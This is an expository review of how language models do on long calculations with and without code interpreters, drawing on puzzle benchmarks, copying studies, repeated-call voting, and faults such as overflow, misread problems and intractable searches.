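**A whole program.** Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, compared several kinds of help on the same puzzles, with five attempts at each size. In one condition, the model wrote a program and Python ran it. In another, the model wrote a program and then worked out by itself what the program would do. In a third, it had a scratchpad for saving its position so that it could continue a long answer over several turns. DeepSeek-R1 solved the Tower of Hanoi this often:

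| Help | 5 disks | 7 disks | 9 disks | 13 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Program run by the model itself | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Scratchpad | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Program run by Python | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The other three models had the same pattern at the larger sizes. With Python they solved every puzzle, and without it they solved none with 9 disks or more. Writing the right program therefore isn't enough if the model then has to execute it itself.

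The same study includes Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order. With Python, DeepSeek-R1 got 5 of 5, Qwen 3 got 2 of 5, and DeepSeek-V3 got 1 of 5 at every size from 3 to 13 blocks. One would expect accuracy to stay constant like this if each program works either at all sizes or at none. The two reasoning models wrote a working program every time, and the two ordinary models usually didn't.

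The results on the other two puzzles are less useful. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps two rows of coloured pieces by sliding and jumping. None of the four models solved any instance with Python in 120 attempts. Song and colleagues conclude that these models can't solve the puzzle even with tools. But with three pieces of each colour, the board has only 140 possible arrangements, so a simple search program would solve it almost instantly. The failures must come from the programs the models wrote or from how the researchers scored them.

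In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. With a boat for three people, no solution exists for more than five pairs. Lawsen pointed out that Shojaee and colleagues had included these unsolvable puzzles and counted them as failures. Song and colleagues say they kept the original boat sizes, yet they report that DeepSeek-R1 with Python solved puzzles with 7 to 13 pairs in 4 of 5 attempts. These two statements can't both be true, so those scores are not evidence that Python helped.

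Two other studies restricted the puzzle to solvable cases. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves, but had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle has many solutions and the smaller one very few, so the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty when a model has to search for a solution. It works well for the Tower of Hanoi, where every step follows from a known rule.

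Khan and colleagues gave two models a Python interpreter and asked them to solve a river-crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four. GPT-4o rejected an exhaustive search as too slow and ran a rule of thumb it had made up instead. The resulting moves broke the puzzle's rules, and the model didn't catch the error. The reasoning model o4-mini also started with a faulty plan, but it simulated the plan in Python, found the error, and switched to a plan that worked. Without tools, o4-mini had failed at five pairs and sometimes answered that the puzzle was impossible. This is a case study of a few conversations, so it illustrates how a model can use an interpreter to test a plan but doesn't measure how often that happens.

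The Tower of Hanoi results partly support both sides of the dispute. The unaided models couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure, even in short instalments, as Shojaee and colleagues had claimed. But they could write a correct general solution, as critics of that work had claimed, and running it in an interpreter solved the puzzle. Researchers still use the puzzle without tools to measure how well models execute a procedure. *LEAD* (2026), for example, puts the best strategy in the prompt and asks for every move and position, which separates errors in choosing a move from errors in updating the position.

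### A puzzle that no model has memorised

A model may have seen the solution to the Tower of Hanoi in training, since the puzzle is in many textbooks. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) instead tests models on random problems, so they can't have seen the answers. The researchers control the length of each problem, and each step has only one right answer.

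The problem uses arithmetic on 0 and 1 in which 1 + 1 = 0, called GF(2), so a sum is 1 if an odd number of its terms are 1, and 0 otherwise. The hidden formula is a sum of many terms. Each term multiplies three of twelve *data* bits by a *switch* bit that appears in no other term, so the term equals 1 only if all four bits are 1.

At each step, the first g terms are known, where g is the *depth*, and the model has to find the next one. It receives 32 rows, each giving the values of all the bits and of the whole formula. In every row, the switch for the next term is on, the switches for later terms are off, and the switches for earlier terms are set at random. There are 220 ways to choose three data bits out of twelve, so a random guess is right about 0.45% of the time.

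Suppose g = 2. Term 1 uses switch 1 and data bits 1, 2 and 3, and term 2 uses switch 2 and data bits 2, 4 and 5. Two rows already narrow down term 3:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier switches that are on | 1 and 2 | 2 only |
| Data bits that are 0 | 4 and 9 | 1 and 7 |
| Value of the formula | 0 | 1 |
| Term 1 | 1 | 0, because its switch is off |
| Term 2 | 0, because bit 4 is 0 | 1 |
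| Sum of the known terms | 1 | 1 |
| Term 3 must be | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, term 3 equals 1, so all three of its data bits are 1, which rules out bits 4 and 9. That leaves 120 of the 220 possibilities. In the second row, term 3 equals 0, so at least one of its data bits is 0, so it must include bit 1 or bit 7. That leaves 64. Each row removes roughly half of the remaining possibilities, so 32 rows are usually more than enough at any depth.

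The amount of calculation grows with depth. On average, half the earlier switches are on in each row, so at g = 255 a solver has to evaluate about 128 known terms for each of 32 rows, or about 4,100 in all. One mistake flips the sum of the known terms between 0 and 1, which makes the row misleading. A model that evaluates each term correctly 99.9% of the time gets one row right about 88% of the time and all 32 right only about 2% of the time.

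### Closing off the shortcuts

A test like this is useful only if a model must do the calculation to find the answer. Koplow and colleagues chose each term's data bits independently at random, so the earlier terms give no information about the next one. They also made sure that a solver ignoring the earlier terms learns almost nothing from the rows.

If m earlier switches are on in a row, the value of the formula matches the value of the unknown term with a probability that differs from 50% by

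½ |1 − 2ρ|^m

where ρ is the chance that a randomly chosen term equals 1 when its switch is on. The researchers fixed the number of 1s among the data bits to bring ρ as close as possible to one half. With twelve data bits, ten of them are 1 in every row, and ρ is 120/220, or about 0.55. One active earlier term then leaves a bias of 4.5 percentage points, two leave 0.4, and the bias soon becomes negligible.

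This formula treats each row separately. Because all the rows share the same hidden terms, a solver might still learn something by comparing them. Koplow and colleagues therefore simulated ideal solvers that had only part of the information. At depths of 31 and above, none of these could solve the task, while the solver with both the rows and the earlier terms kept a high success rate.

### Results with and without code

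The researchers first tested four Qwen3 models with 4 or 30 billion parameters, on 500 problems at each of six depths from 0 to 31. Without code, the smaller ordinary model never did better than guessing, and even the strongest model, a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model, was close to chance by depth 31. The researchers then let the models write code, which a sandbox ran up to ten times per problem. With code, the larger reasoning model was nearly perfect at the larger depths, and the smaller one remained highly accurate. The two ordinary models improved, but their accuracy still declined with depth, so access to an interpreter didn't fully make up for weaker programming ability.

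Koplow and colleagues also estimated how many of the earlier terms each model effectively used, by comparing its accuracy with that of a simulated solver that was given only some of them. As the depth grew, the 30-billion-parameter models without code used only about 70% to 85% of the information in each additional term, so they fell further behind. With code, all four models used nearly all of it.

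They then tested two much stronger models at high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8:

| Depth g | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, no code | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

At depth 255, both models were nearly always right with code, but neither did better than guessing without it. GPT-5.6 Sol's last figure leaves out four runs that ended in server errors. Counting them as failures gives 44 of 50, or 88%. All the runs without code at these depths finished, so server errors don't explain the low scores.

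The test includes no depths between 15 and 127, so it doesn't show where each model starts to fail. Stronger models fail at greater depths, since the 30-billion-parameter model was already near chance at 31, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol made no errors at 15 and was still slightly above chance at 127. Both companies have since released newer models, which may fail at even greater depths.

### Having a program without being able to run it

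Code could help for reasons other than exact execution. Writing a program might lead a model to a better method, or the extra turns might give it a chance to correct itself. Koplow and colleagues tested these explanations on the two Qwen3 reasoning models.

The researchers took cases in which a model had just solved the step at depth 31 with code. They left the entire conversation in place, including the working program and its output, but told the model it could no longer run code. They then gave it new rows for the step at depth 32 and let it make a prediction and up to three revisions. The program needed only the new data and one more known term, so the model already had a correct method in the conversation.

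Without an interpreter, both models fell to chance, even with a correct program and three chances to revise. In 500 trials for each model and attempt, the 4-billion-parameter model got 0.2% right at first and 0% after revising, and the 30-billion-parameter model stayed at 0.4%. Shojaee and colleagues got a similar result when they put the Hanoi algorithm in the prompt, as did Song and colleagues when models had to work out the output of their own programs. The circuit experiment gives the clearest evidence of the three, because the same model had succeeded with the same program one step earlier.

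A second experiment limited how many times a model could run code at depth 127. One run was often enough for the 30-billion-parameter model, but the smaller model often made mistakes in its first program and needed several rounds of running and repairing it. Single-turn use can be enough for this task because one program can do all the calculation. Malach and colleagues found that single-turn use fails on long sums, where their networks had to copy the numbers into the call. The model here also has to put the known terms and the rows into its program, but a good language model can evidently copy a few thousand symbols correctly most of the time.

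Running code added little overhead. At depth 31, the smaller models used up to 35% more tokens in total, while the 30-billion-parameter models often used fewer, because a short program replaced a long calculation in text. Execution in the sandbox took less than a second.

### One step at a time

The benchmark scores each step separately and always gives the model a correct list of earlier terms, so a mistake at one step never affects the next. Finding the whole formula would be much harder. A model that got each step right 98% of the time would find 255 terms in a row about 0.6% of the time.

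That calculation assumes the model writes a new program for each step. The method is the same at every depth, so a single program could instead loop over all the steps, using the term found at each step in the next one. Koplow and colleagues didn't test this.

They argue that the benchmark is general because a large enough formula of this kind can represent any computable function. But this doesn't show how hard it is to find a method for solving a given problem. Here, a short program recovers the next term at any depth, and a capable model can write it. The results therefore apply most directly to problems with a short method and a long calculation, such as adding, sorting and the Tower of Hanoi. When a model doesn't know a correct method, as in GPT-4o's attempt to take 20 pairs across the river, the interpreter still executes the incorrect method exactly.

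## Moving long data in and out, and calling a model inside a loop

A program that loops over its data is as long for ten numbers as for ten million. But the number of things the model must get right still grows with the input if the model has to write the data into the program, or if the program has to call the model on each item.

### Typing the data into the program

The object-counting prompt of Gao and colleagues shows the first problem on a small scale. To count the vegetables in a sentence, the model writes one line for each kind with its quantity, then one line that adds the quantities. With 500 kinds, the adding line would stay the same, but the model would have to write 500 lines above it. In a similar task about rows of coloured objects, accuracy stayed close to 100% as the rows got longer. But the row in the prompt's example has only six objects, so this task hardly tests copying.

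Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, tested copying directly. They gave 11 open-weight models, with 3 to 236 billion parameters, lists of 28-digit decimals such as 56745205.12641613782888039275. The models had to write Python code that contained every number. In one batch, the code only had to store each number in its own variable. In the other, it also had to add them up, still with a separate variable for each number. A run was perfect if every number appeared in the code exactly. Each percentage for perfect runs comes from 1,100 runs:

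| Numbers in the list | Perfect runs, storing only | Perfect runs, storing and adding | Average share of numbers copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 39% | 63% |
| 300 | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Model size did not predict accuracy well. With 100 numbers, gpt-oss-120b was perfect in every run and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was perfect in 94.5% of runs, but the largest model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, was not perfect in any.

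Compounding error can't explain the drop to zero. On lists of 100 numbers, gpt-oss-120b copied about 20,000 numbers in total without a mistake. If it had been as accurate on longer lists, it would have copied most lists of 500 perfectly, but it copied only 36% of the numbers on average. Haque and colleagues argue that models lose track of their position in long lists. A limit on output length is another likely cause, since the best runs of the two strongest models stopped at 271 and 259 numbers out of 500. A tokeniser that groups digits in threes needs about 5,500 tokens for 500 of these numbers, plus more for the code. But an output limit alone wouldn't easily explain why 57% of the runs at 500 contained none of the numbers. The researchers didn't analyse the raw outputs, so they can't separate the two causes.

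### Stronger models and repetitive data

The benchmark includes none of the strongest commercial models. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 on copying strings of 30 to 3,000 letters, and they copied random letters almost flawlessly. But 3,000 characters is only about 100 of the benchmark's decimals, which is shorter than the lengths at which the open-weight models collapsed.

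The same models often failed on long runs of one letter. Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 characters when asked to copy 300 b's. Other attempts stopped too early or returned nothing.

In June 2026, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*) gave five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the more practical task of turning 200 to 500 measurements into a Python list. The measurements came from simulated physical signals, such as a swinging pendulum, that repeated every 2 to 10 values. All five models failed on many of the lists, and accuracy fell as the lists got longer. Output limits probably didn't cause the failures, because every model could write at least 8,192 tokens and the numbers had only two decimal places.

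Both teams think the models copy partly as the small transformers described earlier do, by searching the original for what they have just written and copying what comes next. In 3, 7, 3, 7, 3, 7, the pair "3, 7" occurs three times, so the model can't tell how far it has got or when to stop. Wen, Zhang and colleagues tested this with strings of 1,000 letters built from a short repeated block, and accuracy fell as more copies of the block were left intact.

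Haque and colleagues chose random digits, expecting them to be especially hard because nothing in the surrounding text helps a model notice a wrong digit. For stronger models, though, regular data seems to be harder. Much real data is regular, including sensor readings, columns of zeros and lists of yes-or-no values. Neither test covers the newer models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released.

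A different way of labeling positions can largely fix the problem in small networks. Wen, Zhang and colleagues label each token with its line and its place in that line, so an item and its copy share the same place number. Their one-layer transformer copied strings more than 1,000 times longer than those in training. Guo and colleagues built a two-layer network that records each token's distance from a start marker as remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. The combination repeats every 5,005 positions. Trained on strings of up to 2,000 letters, the network was nearly perfect up to 5,000, but at 5,008 its accuracy on random strings was 0.35%. Both designs require changing and retraining the network, so they don't help someone who uses an existing model.

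### Passing a name instead of the data

The simplest remedy is to let the program read the data itself. If the numbers are in a file with one whole number per line, the model only has to write:

```python
total = sum(int(line) for line in open("numbers.txt"))
```

The line is the same for 100 numbers or a million. The model has to get the file name right, but it doesn't write out any of the numbers. Programmers call this *passing by reference*, because the code passes the name of the data instead of the data itself.

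The same idea works when one tool's output is another tool's input. Without it, each tool returns its full result as text, and the model has to retype whatever the next tool needs. In *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents* (2025), a program stores large results in a separate memory and gives the model a short identifier for each one. When the model uses an identifier in a call, the program replaces it with the stored data before the tool runs. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), the model writes Python code that works directly on objects in the computer's memory.

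*Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) compares the two approaches in a working search assistant. In one version, the model retypes the records a search returns. In the other, the records go straight to the user's screen, and the model receives only the number of records and the search terms. The retyped records became less accurate as the tables grew, and the length of the conversation was not the cause. In the second version, the model can still misinterpret the request and search for the wrong thing, but it can't change a value in a record.

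Passing by reference requires data that an exact program can read, such as a file with one number per line. It doesn't work for counting one kind of item in a sentence that mixes vegetables with furniture, because something has to decide which items to count.

### When the code has to contain the data

Some programs have to include their data, such as a table of cryptographic constants. Haque and colleagues recommend adding checks to this code but didn't test any. Counting the items reveals a missing number but not a wrong digit. A *checksum*, a short value computed from the whole text, reveals almost any change. But it has to come from the original data, and a program that can read the original could load it instead. Checksums are therefore most useful when the data must be part of the code, or when the supplier of the data publishes one.

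If a program can check the copy, it can call the model again after an error. A model that copies a list perfectly 44% of the time needs 2.3 attempts on average. Retrying wouldn't have helped with the longer lists, where none of the 4,400 runs was perfect. Splitting the lists might have helped, since gpt-oss-120b copied 100 numbers perfectly every time. Five requests for 100 numbers each should therefore be enough to copy a list of 500 correctly.

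A system can also constrain what the model writes. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to reproduce random keys and passages from contracts, scientific articles and code. Without help, the models copied 52% of the passages exactly, on average. Allowing only text that continued a passage in the source also gave 52%. Always copying the longest matching passage gave 26%, because this rule doesn't determine where a passage should end.

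Zhang and colleagues' own system, CopyGen, adds a small trained component that decides when to start copying and how far to go. It then checks each copied token against the model's predictions and stops at the first doubtful one. CopyGen raised average accuracy to 70%, and accuracy on random keys from 55% to 88%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same tasks raised the average to 91%, and the two together reached 95%, which still left one passage in twenty wrong.

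### Reading long results back

A program's output can be as long as its input, and errors compound again if the model retypes it. At one token per number and one error per 10,000 tokens, a model would retype a sorted list of 10,000 numbers perfectly only about 37% of the time. A model could also make mistakes copying a correct list of Tower of Hanoi moves into its answer, because the list contains many repeated sequences. The program can avoid these errors by saving the result to a file for the user.

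Sometimes the model needs part of a long result to decide what to do next. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents, cuts off tool results after 100,000 characters and lets the agent search or page through the rest. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends saving long output to a file and keeping only a short entry in the model's context, such as the command that produced it. It gives the example of a catalogue of skills that drifted from the original as each agent session rewrote it and passed it on to the next. Files prevent this kind of drift, but the model still has to choose which part to read and can miss the part that matters.

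### Asking the model about every item

Some tasks have no exact rule for each item. A program can loop over 1,000 customer complaints, but deciding whether each one is about a late delivery takes a language model. The loop ensures that the model sees every complaint once, by itself, but the model can still classify it wrongly. As with images of handwritten digits, if each answer is right with probability q, independently of the others, all N answers are right with probability q^N.

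This standard is sometimes too strict. A user who only wants to know how many complaints are about late deliveries may not mind a few wrong answers, some of which will cancel out. The standard is right when every answer matters, for example when each one triggers a refund.

Asking several times and taking the most common answer makes errors much rarer. With a 1% error rate and three independent answers to a yes-or-no question, the majority is wrong only if at least two answers are wrong. The probability of this is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The chance of getting every item right is then:

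| Items | One answer each | Three answers each | Five answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 74% | 99% |
| 10,000 | effectively zero | 5% | 91% |

Three answers cost three times as much as one, but they cut the error rate by a factor of more than 30.

### A million steps in a row

In a loop over complaints, a wrong answer affects only one complaint. In many other tasks, each step starts from the result of the previous one, so a single error can spoil everything after it. One such task is the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, the million-step task that Meyerson and colleagues' system finished without an error. Each call to the model received only the current position and returned one move and the resulting position. A program repeated the call until one answer led the vote by the required margin.

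By the voting formula given earlier, if each answer is right 99% of the time, the system solves the whole puzzle about 34% of the time with a required lead of three votes and about 99% of the time with a lead of four. With a lead of four, each move takes only about 4.1 calls on average, because the first four answers usually agree. Each extra vote of lead makes a wrong result about 99 times rarer, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

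A few lines of Python solve the Tower of Hanoi, so it doesn't need any of this. The result matters for long tasks in which every step needs a model.

### Steps that voting can't fix

Voting works only if errors vary from one answer to the next. A 1% error rate could also mean that the model always gets the same ten complaints out of 1,000 wrong, perhaps because their wording is ambiguous. Voting would not correct those errors, however many times the model was asked.

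*LEAD* looks for such steps in two puzzles, with a separate call for each move. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's errors were spread evenly across steps, at no more than 8% per step with up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, the models made almost no errors on most steps but got a few steps wrong more than half the time.

If a model is right 40% of the time at a step and otherwise always makes the same mistake, voting makes the result worse. With a required lead of three votes, the right answer wins only about 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers this further. The next call can't repair the error, because it receives only the current position, not the moves that led to it.

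The method that the paper proposes, also called LEAD, lets the model look ahead. It first asks for the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the calls agree. If they don't, it asks for the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then takes a vote on the next move. Looking ahead can help because a wrong move may lead to an obvious problem a few moves later. The share of Checker Jumping puzzles solved was:

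| Model | Pieces of each colour | Voting on single moves | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 96% | 100% |

With voting alone, GPT-5.2 solved nearly every puzzle with 16 pieces of each colour and none with 15. The 15-piece puzzle takes only 255 moves, far fewer than the million that Meyerson and colleagues completed. The failures therefore depend more on a few particular positions than on the number of steps, so q^N with an average q would not predict them.

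LEAD has a similar weakness. If every call gives the same wrong move, LEAD accepts it without looking ahead. The researchers found that different models struggle with different steps, so calling several models could help, but they didn't test this.

### Code that calls a model only where it needs one

In *recursive language models*, the user's whole prompt becomes a variable in a running Python session. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* describes this approach as the logical end point of passing by reference. The model writes code that inspects the text, cuts it into pieces, and can call a model on each piece. To find every date in a 1,000-page contract, for example, the code could loop over the pages and combine the answers.

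The model doesn't have to copy the contract, but it can still make an error on each page, and it has to decide where to cut the text. If a deadline on page 900 depends on a definition on page 12, a model given only page 900 can't work out the date. Cutting the text into pieces works best when the answer for each piece doesn't depend on the other pieces.

Another approach is to call the model less often. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this for office tasks that people repeat many times. An ordinary computer-use agent looks at the screen and asks a model to choose every click each time it does the task. Suh and colleagues instead turn one of the agent's attempts into a program. The program fixes the order of steps, the loops and the branches, and calls a model only for decisions that depend on the screen, such as finding a button or checking whether a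 menu has opened. Other models then judge test runs of the program, and a coding model corrects it.

The researchers measured how often each system completed a task once, and how often it completed the same task three times out of three:

| Benchmark | Model | Agent, one run | Program, one run | Agent, all three runs | Program, all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | GPT-5.6 Terra | 55.9% | 53.6% | 34.6% | 50.4% |
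| OSWorld | Claude Opus 5 | 74.1% | 72.9% | 68.4% | 72.0% |
| ScienceBoard | GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.0% | 29.2% | 13.6% | 26.0% |
| ScienceBoard | Claude Opus 5 | 38.7% | 48.7% | 29.6% | 42.6% |

On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks, the programs did slightly worse than the agents in a single run but were more consistent. A program tends to work every time or not at all, whereas an agent makes all its decisions again on each run. The agents cost 15 to 217 times as much per run. Suh and colleagues estimate that the savings from using a program cover the cost of creating it after 3 to 27 runs.

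These benchmarks don't vary the size of each task, so they don't measure how accuracy changes as the input grows. One example, in which an agent had to make the background of every slide in a presentation blue, suggests how accuracy might change. The agent tried the menus first, then used code to change every slide. The first version of the program copied only the agent's early clicks and turned just one slide blue. The corrected version changes all the slides with one piece of ordinary code, then calls a model only to find the menu and reload the file. It should need the same number of model calls for 10 slides as for 1,000.

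## Wrong programs, slow programs and when to use one

An interpreter runs a program exactly as written, even if the program solves the wrong problem or would take a century to finish. A program can edit 1,000 slides as easily as 10, but it can also repeat the same mistake on all of them.

### Programs for the wrong problem

One question in GSM8K, the benchmark of grade-school word problems, concerns a man called Allan. He has 40 cannolis and twice as much corn. He then buys 60 more cannolis "and 40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". The question asks how many of both he has in total, and the answer key says 200. Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, gave this question to two small language models, and both answered 240:

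| Quantity | Reading that gives 200 | The models' reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cannolis | 40 + 60 = 100 | 40 + 60 = 100 |
| Corn at the start | 2 × 40 = 80 | 2 × 40 = 80 |
| Corn bought | 60 − 40 = 20 | 100 − 40 = 60 |
| Total | 200 | 240 |

The models subtracted 40 from all 100 cannolis instead of from the 60 that Allan had just bought. Their arithmetic is correct, so a Python program with the same steps would also print 240. A vote between the two models wouldn't help either, because they misread the sentence in the same way. The sentence is badly written, and even Sadhu and colleagues explain the intended reading as 40 − 40 = 0 extra corns, which would make the total 180.

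Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make a wrong plan and how often they only miscalculate. They took 100 GSM8K problems and replaced the numbers with random ones at six levels of size, the largest between 1 and 10 million. When a model's answer was wrong, GPT-4o rewrote its reasoning as a Python program, leaving any faulty logic in place, and Python ran the program. If the program gave the right answer, the model had only miscalculated or miscopied a number. If it didn't, the plan was wrong. The rate of wrong plans therefore estimates the errors that would remain if the model delegated all its arithmetic:

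| Model | Wrong plan, small numbers | Wrong plan, millions | Miscalculation, small numbers | Miscalculation, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3% | 38.5% | 3.6% | 37.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5% | 17.3% | 0.5% | 38.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.1% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

Miscalculations increased much faster than wrong plans as the numbers grew. In the weaker models, wrong plans also became more common, although the same plan works for numbers of any size. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that large numbers are unfamiliar to these models, since 95% of the numbers in GSM8K are below 1,000. That unfamiliarity may also partly explain why Codex's programs did worse on GSM-Hard. The stronger models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, made wrong plans about 5% of the time whatever the size of the numbers.

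*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested planning and calculation separately. The planning test replaced the numbers with letters, so if Weng earns $x an hour and works for y minutes, the right answer is x × y/60. Averaged over four models, writing out the steps raised accuracy by 59 percentage points on calculation but only 7 on planning. Written working therefore helps these models mainly with the part an interpreter could do. Even the largest of the four, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, found the right expression for only 77% of the problems with letters.

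A question's wording can matter more than the size of its numbers. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite classic programming problems as unfamiliar stories until a panel of other models failed to solve them. Automatic checks rejected rewrites that changed the correct answers. On problems for which a fast method exists, the average accuracy of 12 models fell from 86% to 56%. Faulty rewrites may explain some of the drop, since human checkers found that 20 of 480 sampled statements had changed the task or introduced an error.

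Mistakes of this kind are hard to notice. *Error-Driven Prompt Optimization for Arithmetic Reasoning* (2025) sorts the faulty programs a model writes about tables of figures into six types. Four types give a wrong answer without warning, because the program picks the wrong numbers, combines them wrongly, or gets the scale or the sign wrong. Only the other two, invalid code and crashes, produce an error message. Bai and colleagues found that in 36% of 615 wrong answers to competition problems, all the code had run without an error. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends separately checking whether the program matches the question.

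### Programs that are right only on small inputs

A program can also solve the right problem and fail once the numbers become large. *CodeHacker* (2026), which presents a system that searches for inputs that break programs, gives the example of adding the squares 1² + 2² + … + N². In C++, the usual type for whole numbers holds values up to 2,147,483,647. For N = 1,860 the sum is 2,146,682,110, which fits. For N = 1,861 the sum is too large, which is called *integer overflow*, and the program typically returns a negative number. Tests would miss this fault if they only used values of N up to 1,860.

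Python's whole numbers have no upper limit, but its decimal (*floating-point*) numbers keep only about 16 significant digits. A program might use `int(n / 2)` to halve a whole number and drop any remainder, which first computes a floating-point result. This method is correct for every positive n up to 9,007,199,254,740,994 and wrong by one for the next number. The expression `n // 2` uses only whole numbers and is correct at every size. Floating-point errors can also build up over many steps. Starting from 0 and adding 0.1 ten times gives 0.9999999999999999 in Python instead of 1.

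*PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) tested code from six models in five programming languages. Common faults included integer overflow, reading past the end of a list, and trying every possibility, which becomes too slow on large inputs. The models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old.

Tests often miss these faults because their inputs are too small or too ordinary. He, Choi and colleagues (2025) report in *HARDTESTGEN* that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a large collection of programming problems, are wrong. In another collection, CodeContests, 46% of the programs that pass the tests give correct answers but are too slow to pass tests written by people. In *OJBench* (2025), every model's score fell as the researchers added test cases.

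One example in *HARDTESTGEN* uses trees, in which every point except the root has one link leading towards the root. The task is to add up every point's distance to the root. A simple program follows the links from each point to the root. In a tree of 100,000 points grown at random, the average path has about a dozen links, so the program takes about a million steps. If the points form a single chain, it takes about 5 billion. A better program uses the distance already found for the next point towards the root to calculate each point's distance, which takes about 100,000 steps for either shape. Random tests rarely contain a long chain, just as random sums rarely contain a long carry.

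Even official contest tests can miss such cases. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a program that passed every official test for a USA Computing Olympiad problem but exceeds the time limit on an input of size 200,000 in which every game ends in a tie. On that input, a clean-up loop in the program would run 200,000² = 40 billion times.

He and colleagues address this by having a language model write programs that generate test inputs, because models struggle to write large valid inputs directly. Some generators are designed to break slow or careless solutions. The researchers run up to eight human-written programs per problem to get the expected outputs, and keep only test cases on which these programs agree. With the new tests, the share of accepted programs that were correct was 11 percentage points higher than with earlier tests.

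Unlike misreading, these faults depend on the size or shape of the input. A program with an overflow fault is always correct on inputs below a certain size and usually wrong above it, so its accuracy on small inputs does not predict its accuracy on large ones.

### Programs that take too long

Delegating a calculation removes mistakes, but the computer still needs time to do it. Sorting a million numbers takes about 20 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do in less than a second. Other problems have short, correct programs that would never finish in practice.

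In Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, a program can easily find a valid plan by putting every block on the table and then building the target stacks, which takes at most two moves per block. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, like weighted model counting, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case. Lawsen points out that Shojaee and colleagues' prompt asked for the shortest plan, although their scoring accepted any valid one. A model that followed the prompt therefore attempted a much harder task than the test required.

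The simplest way to find the shortest plan is to search through the possible arrangements of the blocks. If the table has room for any number of stacks, a computer that checks 100 million arrangements per second would take this long to go through them all:

| Number of items | Comparisons to sort that many numbers | Arrangements of that many blocks | Time to check every arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
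| 5 | about 12 | 501 | effectively none |
| 10 | about 33 | 59 million | 0.6 seconds |
| 15 | about 59 | 66 trillion | 7.6 days |
| 20 | about 86 | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | about 100,000 years |

A computer ten times faster could sort almost ten times as many numbers in the same time. It still couldn't handle an 11th block in the block search, because each block beyond the tenth multiplies the number of arrangements by more than ten. Better search programs skip most arrangements, so they can handle more blocks, but no known method stays fast on the hardest large cases.

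Sayeedi and colleagues built their benchmark from pairs of problems that differ in one detail. In each pair, one problem has a fast method and the other is *NP-complete*, meaning it is NP-hard but a proposed solution is easy to check. For example, a program can quickly find out whether two colours are enough for the points of a network if linked points must have different colours, but with three colours the problem is NP-complete. The 12 models wrote correct programs for 63.8% of the problems with fast methods and 35.4% of the NP-complete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of them, scored 94.4% and 68.4%.

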